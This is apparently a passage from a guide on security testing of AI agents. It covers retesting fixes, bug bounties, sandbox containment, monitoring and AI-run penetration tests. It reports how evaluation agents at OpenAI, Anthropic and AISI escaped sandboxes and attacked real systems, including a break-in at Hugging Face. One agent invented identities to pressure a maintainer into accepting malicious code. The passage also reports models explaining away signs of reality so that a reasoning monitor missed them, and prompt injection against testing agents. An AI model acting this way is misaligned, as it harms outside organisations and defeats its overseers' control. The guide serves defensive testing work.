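A yes to either of the first two questions strengthens the tester's case, and a yes to the third strengthens the vendor's. The retailer has to protect its database whatever the answers are. It should record the finding as open until a test shows that the attack no longer works, because changing the documentation lets the vendor close its ticket but doesn't block the path to the backups.

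### Retesting

After a fix, the tester should repeat the original attack under the original conditions. If the attack used to succeed 5% of the time, 20 failed attempts in a row are weak evidence that the fix worked, because 20 independent attempts would all fail about 36% of the time even if nothing had changed. The tester would need 59 failed attempts in a row to bring this below 5%. If the fix removed the role's access to the backups, the tester can instead try to open them directly. One refused request is then good evidence, because the permission system doesn't behave at random.

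The retest should also include new variations. *From Runnable to Verifiable* cites PVBench, a benchmark in which more than 40% of software patches that passed basic tests failed stricter ones.

A fix can also appear to work because it stops the agent from doing anything. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests, a defence that changed the prompt had its largest effect on Mistral-Nemo-12B, where it stopped 110 attacks, but in 76 of those the agent made no tool calls. The retailer should check that its assistant can still diagnose a payment failure.

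After a model update, the tester should rerun the earlier attacks, including those that failed, and add new ones. A retailer that can't choose its exact model version should retest on a schedule, since the provider might change the model without any visible sign.

### Paying for each bug

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. Paying for each flaw separately encourages researchers to report several small ones and the company to fix them one at a time. Novee's repeated reports on Claude Code followed a similar pattern, with one patch for each flaw. That doesn't prove that payments caused the pattern, or that a single redesign would have prevented all the flaws.

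At the retailer, one researcher might report an attack delivered through a ticket, another through an error log and a third through a tool description. All three attacks would reach the database through the same role, but the company could pay three times and add three filters without fixing the underlying fault.

Separate payments are simple to administer, and they reward reports of small flaws that may need fixing before anyone agrees on a new design. The three entry points may also need separate fixes, because narrowing the role's permissions wouldn't stop a malicious ticket from producing a misleading diagnosis. But the company could group reports by the permission or check they share, and pay extra for a report that identifies the common cause and demonstrates it through more than one route. It would then have a reason to fix the role after the first report instead of the third.

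## How are live tests kept from harming outside systems?

To repeat an attack hundreds of times and then retest the fix, a tester needs an agent that can really open files and send data, because imitation tools would show only what the agent attempts. But each real part can affect systems outside the permitted targets. The ticket tool can write to real customers, the connection that fetches software libraries can reach strangers' servers, and a credential copied from the live shop gives the agent access to that shop.

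Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents they were testing had acted against real outside systems. All three were measuring how well models could hack, so the agents were instructed to attack something and ran without some of the safeguards that customers get. A test of the retailer's assistant is less likely to go this wrong, but it still needs containment because the tester is trying to make an agent misbehave.

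### Three evaluations that reached real systems

According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, its agents ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access but could fetch software through a shared internal service. Agents used that service to get out of the sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to their test, which included some impossible tasks.

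OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service, and they rebuilt it with new restrictions. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

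That case led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the answer. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company.

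Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 300 of the transcripts at random would have had roughly a 1.3% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Even Anthropic's automated search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, so its case involved no escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

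Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the chance of misbehaviour per run can't be taken as 21%. To get a meaningful rate, a tester has to clear up what agents leave outside the sandbox as well as inside it.

| Organisation | What failed | How it came to light | Main changes afterwards |
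|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A shared service offered a way out, and early alerts didn't stop the tests | A security alert, after the victim had announced the break-in | Virtual machines for risky code, two separate layers of network blocking, tools for halting whole groups of tests |
| Anthropic | Nobody had checked that the network was closed | A review of old transcripts | No internet by default, a check before every evaluation, a monitor that can block actions |
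| AISI | Internet access was open, with no monitor designed to watch the runs | An alert about unusual data transfers | Internet access only with a stated reason, finer network controls, live monitoring |

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Google and Meta also traced incidents to misconfigured test environments, and that Meta attributed its own to Irregular. Companies that hire an outside tester should therefore check the tester's environment themselves.

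### A fault in the set-up or in the model?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed what they were told. It withdrew that view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that they were connected to the real internet. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made those signs clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

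Misconfiguration and the model trying to get past its limits both seem to have contributed here, so the connection must be closed in a way that also withstands an attack by the model. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so a tester should start with isolation.

The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed OpenAI's incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decisions staff made after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

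### Scope, accounts and fake data

A live test starts with written permission. The retailer's document should name the cloud account under test, the permitted actions and hours, and the person who can stop the work. The retailer can't give permission on behalf of real customers, the model's provider or the suppliers of the MCP servers, so the document should exclude them unless they have agreed to take part.

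An agent that carries out the test also needs to know its scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to state the targets and limits in every prompt, and to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If a stated fact is false, as it was in July, the model has a reason to treat real systems as fake. Clear instructions help. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. But the model can still ignore instructions, so the cloud settings must also enforce the limits.

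The simplest such boundary is a separate cloud account with no access to the live one. If a malicious script steals the role's credentials there, they work only in the test account. The tester fills that account with invented customers and tickets, since a copy of the real backups would be as sensitive as the original. Fake passwords and keys shouldn't give access to anything, but they can raise an alert when somebody tries them. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind to its research systems.

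### Closing the network

Anthropic now asks evaluators to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own interface, and store the access keys outside the sandbox. The retailer's tester also needs to check whether data can get out, so the tester puts the "attacker's" server inside the closed test network. A fake record can then leave the sandbox and reach that server while remaining under the retailer's control.

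OpenAI's case shows why the tester must also list indirect routes out of the sandbox. A package repository, DNS server or shared storage area may have connections that the sandbox lacks. The tester should download the necessary libraries beforehand, then check that the sandbox can't reach an outside address the tester owns. The tester should repeat this check before every evaluation because settings may have changed.

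For tests of powerful models, Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model itself try to escape its sandbox. The test should run without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should be told to stop and report any success.

These precautions matter more when a task is broken, because agents that can't finish a job in the intended way tend to look for another. Anthropic and AISI now check that each task can be solved. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The problem continued after the summer. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had tried to get round its sandbox's network limits after its approved connection failed.

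### Spending limits

Anthropic's incidents each involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A limit on time or money could have cut some of the attacks short, though it wouldn't have closed off the network. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) sets one limit per call and another per session for every tool.

They also derive the best limit for a tool that usually finishes quickly but sometimes runs for a very long time. Suppose a finished result is worth *v* and each hour costs *c*. After *t* hours, the chance of finishing in the next hour is roughly *α*/*t*, where a larger *α* means that very long runs are rarer. Continuing is worthwhile as long as *αv*/*t* is greater than *c*, so the tester should stop at

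**β* = αv / c**

If a scan's result is worth $60, each hour costs $4 and *α* is 1, the limit is 15 hours. The formula includes only the tester's costs, so a scan that might overload the system under test needs a lower limit.

### Watching the run and stopping it

AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of the alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. A fast shutdown does little to prevent harm if the misbehaviour is detected late. Ciaran Martin points out in a commentary published that August that nobody was fully monitoring the agents in real time in any of the three cases.

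OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, though it is easier to detect an attack after studying it. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The live monitors that block actions did catch the behaviour. The retailer should at least check each connection against a list of permitted addresses, because the model's arguments cannot affect that check.

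Someone must also be willing to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the uncertain alert of 27 June would probably have led staff to stop the run. The shutdown steps in the SANS and AWS guidance also apply to tests, but the retailer should shut down the virtual machine as well, because a script may keep running after the model has stopped.

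### When an AI agent does the testing

Companies increasingly use agents to run security tests, as well as testing the agents themselves. The main argument for using agents as testers is coverage. Noumi and colleagues divide security testing into reading code, probing the running program, chaining small flaws into a serious attack, and attacking any model inside the product. A test that omits one of these methods misses the weaknesses that only that method would reveal. If 30% of the retailer's weaknesses show up only in code and 25% only in the running program, a test limited to those two methods can find at most 55%.

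One agent could in principle do all four and connect the results. It could also run every night, which matters because permissions change between yearly tests. OpenAI argues that organisations should have agents continuously try to break the security rules of their live systems. These are good reasons to expect better coverage, but they aren't measurements of it.

Long tests expose a basic weakness. A model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context, and Noumi and colleagues, who built a testing agent called Inspectra, calculate how soon it fills up. With room for 200,000 tokens, 12,000 of them taken by standing instructions, and 28,000 added in each phase of the test, the agent starts to lose its early evidence after

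**(200,000 − 12,000) / 28,000 ≈ 6.7 phases.**

In one of their own runs, the agent confidently described files it had never opened. If a separate agent does each phase and passes on a 1,500-token summary, the same space holds about 125 phases. These are predictions from a simple model. A summary can also leave out the detail that matters, so the raw evidence still has to be stored.

An AI tester can also attack the wrong target. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports on AWS Security Agent, a service that requires customers to prove they own a website before it tests the site. Richard Fan, a researcher, got around that check and had the agent test websites he didn't control. The agent sometimes used more aggressive techniques than it needed. When he gave it an application that exposed passwords, it copied them into its findings, so the retailer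 would have to protect such a report as carefully as the passwords. IANS's advisers recommend confirming ownership again for every target and action, because a check at the start can go out of date.

In Fan's case, the customer manipulated the tester. The system under test can also manipulate the testing agent, because the agent has to read whatever that system sends back. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried 14 variants of prompt injection against the testing framework CAI, and all of them worked at first. After they added four layers of defence, none did. Mayoral-Vilches works for the company that develops CAI. The two researchers also chose both the attacks and the defences, so a new attack might well succeed.

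*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev and Nath, 2026) argues that existing guardrails are a poor fit for such agents because the guardrails' designers assumed a chatbot with trusted input, human supervision and text-only output. PentestGPT has a person check each command before it runs, while HackSynth works without human involvement. Checking every command loses much of the speed of automation, so a reasonable compromise is to require approval only for actions that could change or delete something.

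A hijacked testing agent is probably more dangerous than a hijacked assistant because it has attack tools and a list of the retailer's weaknesses. Noumi and colleagues therefore want a separate program to check the target and budget of every action. The retailer should give the testing agent its own account and access only to the systems in the written scope.

### Production or a copy

A major advantage of testing the live system is that the results don't depend on how closely a copy matches it. A copy may lack a permission that an engineer recently added by hand, a supplier's latest tool description or the real monitoring. Uncertainty about such differences also affected IBM's pre-production tests. A live test can also show whether staff notice an attack and how they respond.

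On a live system, the tester can't send hundreds of malicious tickets to an assistant that engineers are using to keep a shop running, or let a script delete the backups to see what happens. A live test can therefore miss the most damaging attacks, because a careful tester will avoid them. In a copy of the system, the tester can let an attack run to the end, restore the copy and try again.

Testing on a copy of a system can also give the wrong rate of harmful behavior. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A test with a stripped-down harness could therefore greatly exaggerate the risk to customers. A model may also behave differently if it thinks the environment isn't real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took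 harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

An agent tested on a copy of a website may still go to the original. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment in October 2026 by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company gave agents a deliberately impossible task involving a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed Epoch AI's real website. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy, some agents noticed the change and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

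For the retailer, the best arrangement is to run the attacks in a closed copy and use the live system to check that the copy is accurate. The tester can compare the permissions, network rules and tool descriptions of the two systems without attacking either. If the live role can read a storage area that the copy's role can't, the tester should correct the copy and run the ticket attack again.
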